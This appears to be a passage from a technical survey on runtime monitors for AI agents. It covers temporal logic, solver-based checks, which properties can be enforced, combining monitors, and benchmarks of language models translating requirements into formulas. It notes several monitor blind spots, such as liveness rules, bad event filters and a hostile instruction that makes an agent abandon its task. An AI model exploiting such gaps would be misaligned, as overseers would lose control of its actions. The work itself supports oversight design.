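Time limits also depend on which clock the monitor uses. A limit stated in minutes needs timestamps. Ferrando's main experiment instead counted steps in the monitor's own sequence of events, and required an approval no more than six steps old. If someone later filters out diagnostic events to save work, fewer steps separate the approval from the action, and the monitor can accept an approval that is too old.

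Rules that involve arithmetic can be harder to monitor. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) studies rules that compare numbers within and across steps, and reports that monitoring them is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can give the right verdict in every case. The difficulty arises when the verdict depends on whether some continuation could still satisfy the rule. The refund limit avoids this because the monitor only has to add up past payments and compare the total with the limit.

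Signal temporal logic is for measurements that change continuously, such as blood glucose. If an AI system adjusts an infusion pump, one rule might be that the rate never exceeds 5 units an hour, and another that it drops to zero within five minutes of a glucose reading below 70. The logic can give not only a yes or no but also a margin, which is how far the system was from breaking the rule. If the rate was 3.0, then 4.6, then 4.9, the distances from the limit were 2.0, 0.4 and 0.1. Because the rule must always hold, its margin is the smallest of these, 0.1, a warning that the system came close to the limit. Text assistants produce few real measurements. An organisation could use a classifier's toxicity score for each reply, but the margin would describe the score, which may be a poor measure of how toxic the text is.

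### Rules for an SMT solver

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values that make a formula with unknowns true. The theories are the rules of arithmetic, text strings and other data types. The solver reports "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" or, when it cannot decide, "unknown". Ordinary evaluation is enough when every value is already known, as with a single refund, but a solver is useful when some values are not yet known. For example, a shop may require that every accepted return gets a refund, that refunds go only to the original card, and that nobody pays money to a closed card. If a customer's return is accepted but the original card is closed, the solver would report "unsatisfiable", which shows that the agent has no permitted way to handle the case.

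Agent-C uses a solver at runtime because the future of the conversation is unknown. When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the trace, translates the trace and the rules into one formula, and uses the solver Z3 to check whether some continuation could satisfy all the rules. The call goes ahead only if Z3 returns "satisfiable", so a result of "unknown" blocks it.

Kamath and colleagues write their rules in a small language with predicates such as "Before" and "After". The rules can also query the shop's database. One policy requires a refund to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Without the checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to the PayPal account of a customer who had paid by credit card. Agent-C prevented this by checking a condition before the refund. The condition holds if the database confirms that the payment method is the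 original one, or if the method's identifier contains "gift_card".

Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but the condition as printed is looser than the policy. It does not check that the gift card exists or belongs to the customer, which leaves those checks to the refund tool. Such mistakes are easy to make in expressive languages. Kamath and colleagues also warn that joining several "Before" rules to describe a longer sequence can restrict more than the writer intended. To require A, then B, before C, a writer might combine "B before C" with "A before B". This also forbids B unless A has happened first, even in a session where C never happens.

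### Which properties a monitor can decide

No formal language, however expressive, lets a monitor decide every property. A safety property is one that a finite trace can refute, because any violation happens at a particular step and nothing that follows can undo it. An example is "Never disclose account data before authentication".

No finite trace can refute "the agent eventually answers the customer", because the answer might come at the next step, although an answer confirms it. A monitor can neither confirm nor refute "every question eventually gets an answer", because after any finite trace the customer may ask another question, and a pending answer may still come. The usual remedy is to add a deadline. "Every question gets an answer within 24 hours" is a safety property, because a question left unanswered for 24 hours refutes it.

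The end of a session can also settle whether a rule has been broken. One of Kamath and colleagues' example rules requires an agent that opens a file to close it later. An open file doesn't break this rule while the session continues. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C uses the solver to check whether the trace may end there. If the file is still open, the session ends with an error, but the file stays open. Similarly, a hostile instruction that persuades an agent to abandon its task gets past Sapien because, as Tiffany and colleagues point out, giving up involves no unauthorised tool call.

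A monitor that sees only one conversation cannot determine whether an agent treats different users equally, whatever formal language it uses. Suppose a shop's agent offers a voucher to one customer with a late parcel and only an apology to another. Each conversation may be acceptable by itself, and the problem appears only when someone compares them. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties. To check them, an organisation can compare logs from many conversations, or replay a conversation with only the customer's name changed.

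The monitor can also enforce a stricter rule that applies to one run, for example that the component deciding on vouchers never receives the customer's name or address. The decision then cannot depend on those fields, though it may still depend on something correlated with them, such as writing style. The rule would also block legitimate uses of the address, such as checking whether the courier serves that area.

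### From detecting a violation to preventing it

A monitor that reads yesterday's log can discover that the agent disclosed a balance to the wrong person, but it can't take the balance back. Prevention requires the monitor to decide before the action takes effect. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what is possible for a mechanism that watches a program's steps and terminates the program when it is about to break a policy. He derived three conditions:

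1. The policy must judge each run by itself, because the mechanism sees only one.
2. A run that has broken the policy must not become acceptable by continuing, because the program might stop before it makes amends.
3. Every violation must show after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, so stopping execution can enforce only safety properties. Schneider represented these policies as security automata. His simplest example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state where everything is allowed, and reading a file moves it to a state with no transition for sending. If the program then tries to send, the mechanism terminates it. The policy works only if "send" covers every way of sending. An agent that cannot use its email tool might still post the file's contents through a command line.

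In another of his examples, a customer has paid for a service. The automaton can stop the provider from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the provider deliver, because doing nothing breaks no rule. Similarly, a monitor can stop an agent from sending a refund to the wrong card but can't make it send one to the right card.

Some safety properties also cannot be enforced. If no customer may wait more than 60 seconds for a reply, a monitor can detect a breach but cannot prevent it by terminating the agent, because time continues to pass. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's account by separating the actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

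Monitors for AI agents usually block a single action and return the reason, as Hong and colleagues' checks did, and rarely terminate the whole program. The agent does not always find a good alternative to the blocked action. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but fewer than 5% of tasks were completed both safely and correctly in most settings.

A monitor that can change or add actions can enforce some properties that Schneider's mechanism cannot. For example, if every reply about investments must carry a risk warning, the monitor can append one. But Ferrando notes that his proof about blocking does not cover replacement outputs unless they are checked too. Another option is to ask a person to confirm, though people who receive too many requests may stop reading them. Constraining generation prevents the model from producing a forbidden call, but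 it works only for rules that the decoder or solver can evaluate while the model is writing.

### Combining monitors

A realistic policy contains several kinds of rules, and Ferrando argues in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that an organisation should not force them into one formalism. His example is an agent that responds to computer incidents, which may apply a fix only after a recent approval and a recent backup point, and may publish a report only to approved addresses and without secrets. A temporal monitor handled the approvals and backups, and blocked any report labelled as secret. An ordinary program checked each report's address and searched the report's text for a marker that precedes a secret key. Ferrando ran seven scripted sequences with 34 decisions, 28 safe and six unsafe.

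| Active monitors | Unsafe actions that went ahead (of 6) | Safe actions blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal monitor only | 2 | 0 |
| Report checker only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The temporal monitor missed a report sent to an unapproved address and a secret report with the wrong label. The report checker missed a fix made without approval and another whose approval was too old. Ferrando wrote the sequences to include cases that each monitor would miss, so the numbers illustrate how the two monitors catch different violations. They do not estimate how often a single monitor would miss violations by real agents.

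A single expressive language could cover all these rules, but Ferrando keeps them separate, partly because the report checker needs the full text, which the temporal monitor should not receive. Each monitor therefore gets its own filtered view of the events. Someone has to design that view, and a bad filter can lead to wrong verdicts even when the formula is correct. In his test with approvals and reports in separate systems, a temporal monitor that received events only from the reporting system had no record of any approval, so it blocked both legitimate reports.

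Calling the monitors takes little time in itself. Adding eight monitors that returned an answer immediately lengthened a tool call by about 0.9 milliseconds. The monitors' own calculations would add to that, and a slow solver or a language model could take far longer.

Schneider's theory supports this approach, because mechanisms that run side by side enforce all their policies together. A shop could use Cedar for refunds, a temporal monitor for authentication and a pattern for card numbers, and block an action if any of them rejects it. Each addition can only reduce what the agent may do, so it can add false alarms but not false approvals. Sapien applies the same principle when it uses a language model to check whether an email faithfully summarises a document. If a hostile document causes the model to answer "yes" wrongly, the fixed rules still determine who receives the email.

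## Removing ambiguity and filling gaps before translation

Anyone who translates an ambiguous requirement into a formula has to choose one of its meanings, and may do so without noticing. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes a language-model translator for aerospace requirements whose most common failures came from ambiguous wording or missing context. Automated translation alone cannot fully resolve these problems, so the people who own the policy have to fix the wording first.

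### Defects in ordinary requirements

| Defect | Example | What the owner has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A word with several senses | "Refunds need approval" | Approval by a manager, or by the card company? |
| Unclear scope | "Never give out a customer's name and address" | May the agent give out the address alone? |
| A vague threshold | "Pass serious complaints to a person" | Which complaints are serious? |
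| Unstated timing | "The agent confirms each cancellation" | Before or after cancelling, and how soon? |
| An exception stated elsewhere | "No refund if you did not travel", with exceptions in a later section | Which passage prevails? |
| A case nobody considered | A refund rule for a death before the day of travel | What about a death on the day itself? |

Scope problems often come from "not", "only" and "unless". The rule about names and addresses could mean "not (name and address)", which allows a reply containing only the address, or "(not name) and (not address)", which forbids it. "The agent may only refund damaged items" could mean that only damaged items may be refunded (refund → damaged), or that damaged items may be refunded but not exchanged (damaged → not exchange). "No refund unless a manager approves" makes approval necessary (refund → approved), but many readers would also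 assume that approval is enough. On that reading, an approved refund could go ahead even if it broke another rule, such as a limit on the running total.

Vague thresholds need a number or a list, and only someone who knows the work can supply it. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) formalised 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress. An expert who had run dressing experiments in the laboratory supplied the missing values. "Timely" became five ticks of the system's clock in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. The words "valid", "accurate", "correct" and "safe" had slightly different meanings, some of which depended on the others.

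Missing timing is easy to overlook because translators tend to fill the gap with "eventually". The aerospace translator did this, and so does FRET, the NASA tool that Chakraborty and colleagues used. A monitor can never report a violation of an "eventually" rule that has no deadline or other end point, however long the customer waits.

### Two formulas for one sentence

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, found a good example of ambiguity in Ryanair's refund policy. One clause says that passengers may be entitled to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours. It does not specify whether this includes passengers who waited and took the delayed flight, although the policy makes not travelling an explicit condition in other cases. Suppose the airline requires its chatbot to promise a refund for a delay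 only when this clause allows one. Two formulas are defensible:

A: promises refund → delay ≥ 5 hours

B: promises refund → (delay ≥ 5 hours and not travelled)

Formula A follows the words of the clause, and formula B reads the clause in line with the rest of the policy. Here is how they judge a reply that promises a refund:

| Passenger's situation | Formula A | Formula B |
|---|---|---|
| Four-hour delay, did not travel | broken | broken |
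| Six-hour delay, did not travel | satisfied | satisfied |
| Six-hour delay, took the flight | satisfied | broken |

Only the last passenger reveals the difference. A test set without such a passenger would give both formulas the same score.

An SMT solver can search for ambiguity by comparing translations of the same requirement. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* applied this idea to 64 requirements for a dialysis machine. A language model translated each requirement five times, and the solver looked for a state of the machine that one translation allowed and another ruled out. It found at least one such state for 12 requirements (19%). Two of the requirements set air-detection thresholds for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so a flow of exactly 200 mL/min belonged to both ranges.

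The model then used the solver's examples to reword the 12 requirements until all five translations of each one agreed. This shows that the model translates the new wording consistently, but not that the wording sets the boundary the machine's designers intended. The other 52 requirements may also be ambiguous, because a model that defaults to the most common reading can produce the same wrong translation five times.

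### Ambiguity and open texture

The airline can remove the ambiguity in the delay clause by choosing a formula, but other doubts remain after any such choice. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. People keep inventing things that fall in the penumbra, and someone has to decide whether the word applies to each one.

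*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of Hart's later book *The Concept of Law*, calls this feature open texture and gives two reasons for it. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not decided what they want in the cases they don't foresee. When they banned cars from the park, they chose quiet over the convenience of drivers. They never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so there is no decision for further study to reveal.

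A strict definition can remove ambiguity, but it also decides cases that nobody considered when writing it. Hart describes a judge who defines a vehicle as anything that is normally used on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. A program could apply that test, but it would ban the electric toy car and let in bicycles, whatever the consequences for people in the park. Hart objects that such definitions settle future questions "in advance, but also in the dark". Similarly, if an unforeseen case fits a monitor's definitions, the monitor returns an ordinary verdict, with no sign that the case was unusual.

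Hart's critic Lon Fuller thought that a rule's application could be unclear even in the core cases of a word's meaning. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts his counterexample, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in everyday speech, but it is far from obvious that the rule should exclude it. Fuller thought nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose, and a formula about vehicles does not contain that purpose.

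The reply to Fuller is that most cases are unlike the truck. As Schauer explains, Hart believed that the legal sceptics of his day concentrated on difficult appeals and so underestimated how often rules clearly settle a case. In his later chapter, Hart adds that fixed rules work well where few circumstances would change the verdict and the exceptions are easy to describe, as with the rule against killing and its exception for self-defence. Similarly, a ban on vehicles in the park that lists exceptions for ambulances and wheelchairs would settle nearly every case.

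Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, argues that Hart was wrong to think open texture makes legal rules necessarily defeasible, or always subject to exceptions. If Schauer is right, an organisation can reasonably configure its monitor to apply only the listed exceptions, and accept an occasional silly verdict until someone extends the list. This approach works less well where experts disagree about ordinary cases, as clinicians do over some rules about self-harm.

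### What revision achieved for the airline

An and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, also measured how much human revision improved the formal version of the refund policy. They compared the formulas that Amazon's checking service generated automatically with a version that people had revised. The 62 test items came from the policy's own sentences, a language model and three people who wrote questions and answers. The team decided by hand which items the service should approve.

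Besides the delay clause and the question about a death on the day of travel, the revision exposed a contradiction. Near the start, the policy says that passengers get no refund if the flight operated and they did not travel. Later it lists circumstances in which they do. The automatic translation turned these passages into separate rules, including:

flight operated and passenger did not travel → no refund

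airline denied boarding → refund

When the airline turns a passenger away from a flight that then leaves, the first rule forbids a refund and the second requires one. The service therefore classified this situation as impossible, although the exception was written for exactly this case.

The revision took several person-hours.

| Result on the 62 items | Automatic version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
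| Wrong approvals, of 18 items that should not pass | 2 | 0 |
| Correct approvals, of 44 items that should pass | 11 | 20 |

The sample of 18 bad answers is very small. A check that wrongly approved 15% of bad answers would still have about a one in twenty chance of approving none of the 18. The team also ran some of the tests during the revision and held out only about a third of the items, which would include only about six bad answers if they had the same mix as the whole set. The rise in correct approvals is larger, but the revised version still failed to approve 24 of the 44 good answers.

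### Turning answers into structured English

The first step is to turn each doubtful term into a question, such as "Does the five-hour rule cover passengers who flew?" The answer is sometimes in another document. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities in Natural Language* (2026) describes software that writes such a question, retrieves passages from the project's documents and uses a language model to check whether any of them answers it. The policy's owner then has to answer only the remaining questions. Chakraborty and colleagues spent about ten hours over ten weeks clarifying requirements with their expert, or roughly four minutes per requirement, not counting their own work on the formulas.

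The answers belong in written definitions that apply throughout the policy, so that "serious" means the same thing in every rule. The writer can then put each requirement into structured English, which restricts sentence structure. EARS (the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax) provides a few templates with fixed keywords: "while" introduces a state, "when" an event, "if … then" an unwanted situation and "where" an optional feature. A writer who uses "when" has to name an event, but can still use a vague word such as "promptly" later in the sentence.

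FRET (the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool) is stricter, because it has to generate a formula from the sentence. Take a shop's rule that "if a customer reports a serious problem with a product, the agent should bring in a person promptly". Suppose the shop decides that "serious" means an injury and "promptly" means within a minute. FRET's fields would then contain:

| Field | What it specifies | Entry |
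|---|---|---|
| Scope | When the requirement applies | in chat mode |
| Condition | What triggers it | if injury_reported |
| Component | Who or what must respond | the agent shall |
| Timing | When the response must happen | within 60 seconds |
| Response | What must become true | satisfy human_joined |

The entries form the complete requirement when read from top to bottom. Scope, condition and timing are optional in FRET, so the writer has to know what an empty field means.

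A filled field can also have unintended effects. In *Automated Translation of Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors*, Perez, Mavridou and colleagues explain a requirement of the same form, in which an aircraft in flight mode must regain speed within ten seconds. The deadline applies only if flight mode lasts that long. The shop's agent could therefore close the chat 20 seconds after a customer reports a burn without breaking the requirement. FRET's diagrams and simulator can help writers notice such effects. Deleting "in chat mode" would fix this requirement, because the deadline would then still apply after the chat closes.

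Rewriting a requirement in structured English can also lose part of its meaning. One of the dressing robot's requirements was to listen for the user's speech while giving audio feedback, and another was to stop the feedback when the user spoke. Both became the same FRET sentence, which covers stopping but not listening. Chakraborty and colleagues kept a link from every formal requirement to its source, so a reviewer can notice the loss.

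### From FRET to a monitor

Perez and colleagues built the tools that turn such a sentence into a running monitor. For the shop's requirement, the steps would be:

1. FRET translates the sentence into past-time temporal logic. In words, the formula is: "Always, if an injury report began exactly 60 seconds ago and no person was in the chat at that moment, a person has joined since."
2. The shop's developers declare the type of each variable. Both "injury_reported" and "human_joined" are true-or-false inputs.
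3. A tool called Ogma converts the formula and the declarations into Copilot, a language for writing monitors.
4. Copilot produces C code that runs in predictable time and memory.
5. The developers connect this code to the chat system, which has to update the variables and run the monitor at regular intervals. They also write a handler, a piece of code that runs when the formula becomes false.

If a customer reports a burn at 14:00:00 and nobody has joined by 14:01:00, the handler could alert a supervisor. The chat system has to run the monitor every second, because a monitor that ran only when a message arrived could miss the deadline if nobody was typing. FRET also takes "injury_reported" as given, so other software has to work out from the customer's words whether someone was hurt.

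Perez and colleagues tested their aircraft monitor in a flight simulator by making the aircraft stall. The monitor raised the alarm after ten seconds below 100 metres per second. The alarm stayed on after the aircraft recovered, as expected, because the formula begins with "always". The English requirement is a single sentence, but the generated formula fills several lines, and Perez and colleagues warn that writing such formulas by hand is error-prone.

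Once many requirements are in the same form, FRET can also check whether any system could satisfy them all. For the dressing robot, this check found that two requirements conflicted, because one made the robot confirm an ambiguous command immediately and the other made it use several means of communication before confirming. Most of the other problems arose because the requirements did not fully specify the robot's initial state.

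### Defaults with listed exceptions

The airline's contradiction needs a different fix because both rules were clear. One option is to write every exception into the general rule: "flight operated, and passenger did not travel, and airline did not deny boarding → no refund". This is correct, but the condition grows with each exception, and anyone who adds one has to find every general rule it affects.

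Languages for legislation can keep the general rule and its exceptions apart. An and colleagues cite Catala, a language for translating statutes into executable code, which uses defeasible reasoning to handle general rules and their exceptions. A general rule supplies the answer unless an exception overrides it. In plain words, and with an invented exception about visas, the refund policy might become:

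- **Default:** if the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, there is no refund.
- **Exception to the default:** if the airline denied boarding, there is a refund.
- **Exception to that exception:** if the airline denied boarding because the passenger had no visa, there is no refund.

The most specific applicable rule determines the outcome. A passenger who overslept gets no refund, a passenger the airline turned away from an overbooked flight gets one, and a passenger without a visa does not. If two exceptions of equal rank conflict, the airline has to decide which comes first.

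As with the manager's approval, a missing record should not automatically count as "false". If nobody recorded whether the airline denied boarding, the policy could stop the chatbot from promising or refusing a refund until an employee has checked. The policy also needs a rule for cases that no other rule covers, such as the death on the day of travel. An employee can decide the first such case, and the airline can then add the decision to the list.

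That last rule cannot catch every unforeseen case. Fuller's truck fits the definition of a vehicle, so a program would apply the ban without referring the truck to anyone. To find mistakes like this, someone has to review a sample of the cases that the program decided without referral.

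## Translating requirements into formulas

Once the owner of a policy has settled its wording, someone has to write each requirement as a formula. Few people who know the policy also know logic, so researchers have long tried to automate this step. Current language models write formulas that nearly always parse, and most of them are right. But the wrong formulas look much like the right ones, and for some kinds of sentence, most of the formulas are wrong.

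Most of this research uses linear temporal logic, which describes a trace from the current step onwards. Besides "always", it has these operators:

- **eventually p**: p holds now or at some later step.
- **p until q**: q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.
- **p weakly until q**: the same, except that q may never happen, in which case p must hold for the rest of the trace.

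### Filling in templates

The oldest approach is to choose from a list of property specification patterns. Each pattern is a sentence with gaps, paired with a formula that has the same gaps. The translator picks a scope, such as "globally" or "after the customer logs in", then a pattern, such as "it is always the case that …", and fills the gaps with facts. FRET's structured English works in much the same way. The resulting formula is always well formed, but a requirement that fits no pattern needs another method.

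A language model can choose the pattern for each requirement. *Translating Requirements in Property Specification Patterns using LLMs*, by Guidotti, Pandolfo and colleagues, describes a 2024 tool that does this, built for the makers of a camera-based rear-view mirror. The catalogue for the mirror's 46 requirements contained 40 patterns, so few patterns can have served more than one requirement. Using a pattern also doesn't guarantee that its gaps are filled correctly. In one of the paper's examples, the original requirement applies when a distance equals 20 metres, but the version written from the pattern applies whenever the distance is 20 metres or more.

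### Prompting, fine-tuning and decomposition

Without templates, the simplest method is to describe the logic in a prompt, add a few worked examples and ask for a formula. Cohen and Peled, in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, tried this in 2024 with past-time logic. They used one prompt to replace places and conditions with symbols such as q1 and q2, and another to translate the simplified sentence. On 30 test sentences, GPT-3.5 was right 10% of the time when the prompt explained the operators but gave no examples.

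Cohen and Peled also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 570 pairs of sentences and formulas. This raised accuracy to 30%, but the model still failed on small variations. Although the training pairs included "the robot was at q5 three steps ago", the model could not translate an "if ... then" sentence joining two such statements. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the shortage of past-time examples may remain a problem, because monitors often use past-time logic and the published literature contains far more future-time logic.

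Step-by-step decomposition addresses a different weakness, which is that a model can identify the facts in a requirement but fail to combine them correctly. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* reports that GPT-4o, given a single instruction, found 98.5% of the facts in 112 aerospace requirements but wrote only 49 correct formulas (44%). The aerospace translator therefore has the model build a tree by identifying the outermost scope, then splitting the rest at each "and", "if" or "until", and stopping when only single facts remain. A fixed program then converts the tree into a formula.

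GPT-4o reached 88% accuracy with this method, 65% with no tree, and 59% when it had to write the whole tree at once. The gain came from combining the tree with small steps.

### One requirement through a pipeline

Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, combine a fine-tuned model with restricted generation, a parser, a solver and a repair program. Suppose a shop requires that "after a customer withdraws consent, the agent sends no offers until the customer consents again". The requirement would pass through their pipeline as follows:

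1. The shop lists the facts and defines them in English: "withdrawn" (the customer withdraws consent at this step), "offer" (the agent sends an offer) and "consented" (the customer gives consent).
2. The model rewrites the requirement using fixed keywords: "always, if withdrawn, then (not offer weakly until consented)". Constrained decoding blocks most continuations that would break the grammar.
3. A parser converts the keywords into a formula.
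4. Spot, a software library for temporal logic, checks that at least one trace satisfies the formula and at least one breaks it. This excludes contradictions and formulas that are always true.
5. If a check fails, a repair program tries small edits, such as adding a missing bracket, and sends the result back to the parser.

During training, Quansah and Bonnah also rewarded the model for output that passed the parser and Spot. Here is the correct formula for the shop, followed by a plausible wrong one:

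Right: always (withdrawn → (not offer weakly until consented))

Wrong: always (withdrawn → not offer)

Both formulas pass every check in the pipeline, and the wrong one sounds right when read aloud as "if consent is withdrawn, no offer". But "withdrawn" is true only at the step when the customer withdraws consent, so the wrong formula forbids offers only at that step. A monitor can judge each step as it arrives by using a past-time version of the right formula: always (offer → not ((not consented) since withdrawn)).

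| Step | Event | Wrong formula | Right formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer withdraws consent | satisfied | satisfied |
| 2 | Agent sends an offer | satisfied | broken |
| 3 | Customer consents again | satisfied | satisfied |
| 4 | Agent sends an offer | satisfied | satisfied |

Without the brackets in step 2 of the pipeline, the sentence could also mean "(if withdrawn, then not offer) weakly until consented", which lets through the same forbidden offer. Using "until" instead of "weakly until" causes the opposite error, because the formula then requires the customer to consent again eventually. If the customer never does, the agent is in breach even if it sent nothing.

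### Results from 2026

Quansah and Bonnah built their system on Flan-T5-XL, a small model with 3 billion parameters. Their corpus has 218,871 requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace, medical devices and finance, and they held out a tenth of it for testing. They used Spot to compare each formula the system produced with a reference formula. Of these formulas, 86% parsed and passed both of Spot's checks, but only 28% were logically equivalent to the reference. So about two thirds of the formulas that passed every check were not equivalent to the reference.

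General-purpose models did worse on this test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each scored 15% with five examples in the prompt. Both often used names that were not in the supplied list of facts, which makes a formula wrong under this scoring rule even if its structure is correct. These models are now old, and the 28% comes from a small model, so neither figure shows what current models could do with the same data.

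In August 2026, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested newer models without any special training. The 15 test requirements came from seven real software documents and were chosen to range from easy to very hard. Each of six models translated each requirement five times in separate sessions, after seeing two worked examples. Newcomb and Ochoa judged all 450 formulas by hand and accepted any that captured the requirement, even if it differed from their own version.

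| Model | Correct on a single attempt | At least one of five attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% |

The figures for five attempts are useful only to an organisation with someone who can recognise the correct formula. Accuracy varied far more between requirements than between models. One requirement, about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happened, was rated hard, but all six models always translated it correctly because its wording follows the structure of the formula. Only 17% of attempts were right on a short sentence that allowed a manual override except under two named conditions.

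In *LTLGUARD*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (March 2026) used models small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers, so that confidential requirements can stay in-house. Their toolchain restricts the model's output to valid syntax, retrieves similar sentences with their translations as examples, and returns parser errors to the model. They tested it on 70 pairs of sentences and formulas, and counted any formula logically equivalent to the reference as correct.

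| Model | Correct, model alone | Correct, best version of the toolchain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69% | 79% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 31% | 67% |
| Phi-3-Mini-4B | 24% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 7% | 40% |

Most of the improvement came from the retrieved examples. Andresel and colleagues found that, without examples, putting the grammar in the prompt and enforcing it during generation raised Mistral-Nemo's share of valid formulas from 51% to 86% but lowered its share of correct ones from 31% to 27%. Adding examples raised the correct share to 67%.

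### Short sentences and high scores

The literature also contains much higher figures than these. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) cites accuracy of up to 94.4% on public datasets of 36 and 255,000 pairs, for a method that Xu, Feng and Miao published in 2024. People helped by correcting translations, which the system then reused as examples.

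The sentences in public benchmarks tend to be short and regular, such as "Once red, the light cannot become green next." *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* compares three academic datasets with its own aerospace requirements. The academic sentences averaged 15 tokens and the aerospace ones 44, and 10% of the academic sentences had nested conditions, compared with 63% of the aerospace ones. The academic sentences also used placeholders for the facts, so the translator did not have to identify those facts.

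In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) audited four public benchmarks and found further problems. In one, 76% of the test pairs also appeared word for word in the training data. Other pairs had reference formulas that were wrong or were true of every trace. The method of Xu, Feng and Miao scored between 43% and 86% when the team reran it on the cleaned benchmarks with a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

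Saha and colleagues then applied their own system to Virginia's driving laws. The system prompts Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 for several formulas, finds traces on which the formulas disagree, has a model check those traces against the English text, and prompts for revised formulas. Sections of the driving laws average 273 words, while sentences in one of the benchmarks average nine. The initial formulas all had the same meaning for 87% of the benchmark sentences but only 25% of the legal sections.

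No reference formulas exist for these laws, so people judged the results. For each of 106 sections, they looked at one short trace that broke the final formula and decided whether it also broke the law. It did in 89 cases (84%). This test can reveal a formula that forbids something the law allows, but it misses formulas that are too permissive, which is usually the worse mistake for a safety monitor.

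The showcase formula in Saha and colleagues' paper has this flaw. The law tells drivers to pull over for an emergency vehicle as quickly as conditions permit, stop, and stay there until it has passed. The formula requires only that the driver "eventually" be pulled over and stopped until the vehicle has passed. A driver who ignores an ambulance and parks at the kerb an hour later satisfies it, because by then the ambulance has passed. In any trace that violates the formula, the driver never pulls over properly, so the judges would see a real violation and approve the formula.

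### What counts as a correct formula

Scores also depend on how researchers compare a formula with the sentence or with a reference. Comparing the text takes little compute, but it rejects correct answers that are written differently. For example, "refund → approved" and "(not refund) or approved" mean the same thing. Newcomb and Ochoa measured how often two attempts to translate a requirement had the same structure, ignoring the choice of letters. For GPT 5.2, their most accurate model, this happened only 37% of the time, partly because it expressed the same meaning in different ways.

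Some papers score translations by counting overlapping symbols instead of requiring identical text. A bad translation can score well this way, since reversing an implication keeps all the same symbols. GPT-4o's single-prompt formulas for the aerospace requirements scored 0.76 out of 1 on BLEU, a standard overlap measure, although fewer than half were correct. *Translating Biomedical Observations into Signal Temporal Logic with LLMs using Structured Feedback* describes a system that measures similarity of meaning with embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text. That measure may also give a high score to two statements that differ by a single "not".

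Checking for logical equivalence avoids both problems. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) defines success as the share of formulas satisfied by exactly the same traces as the reference, and uses Spot to compare them. But the two formulas must use the same names for the same facts, because Spot treats "human_joined" and "transferred_to_staff" as unrelated.

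The difficulty is greater in first-order logic, which describes objects and the relations between them. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, use the example "Every student passed some exam". A translator can write passing as a relation between a student and an exam, give each student the single property "passed some exam", or refer to grades. All three formulas are defensible, but they use different vocabularies, so a solver cannot simply compare them. Brunello and colleagues recommend giving the translator a list of symbols with their meanings and then scoring by logical equivalence alone. They attribute much of the disagreement over how well language models translate into first-order logic to differences in how researchers set the task. They conclude that leading reasoning models do well when given the list.

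Newcomb and Ochoa used human judges because they can accept unfamiliar names and alternative structures, but human judges are slow and may miss a subtle error. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) instead uses an LLM judge whenever a formula doesn't match the reference exactly. This is faster, but the LLM judge's mistakes then affect the score.

### References that fix one reading

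A reference formula is also a translation, so it reflects someone's reading of the sentence. Andresel and colleagues used the benchmark sentence "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", which is ambiguous in the same way as the rule about giving out a customer's name and address. In the reference formula, the condition is "not (a and b)", but the sentence could also mean "(not a) and (not b)". Their system matched the reference when it had retrieved a nearly identical example, and produced the other reading when it had not.

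That sentence comes from a set of 36 hard sentences, 15 of which had the same structure as an example in the system's store. With those examples removed, Qwen2.5-14B matched the expert's reading in 50% of cases. The same output scored 64% when Andresel and colleagues also accepted other plausible readings.

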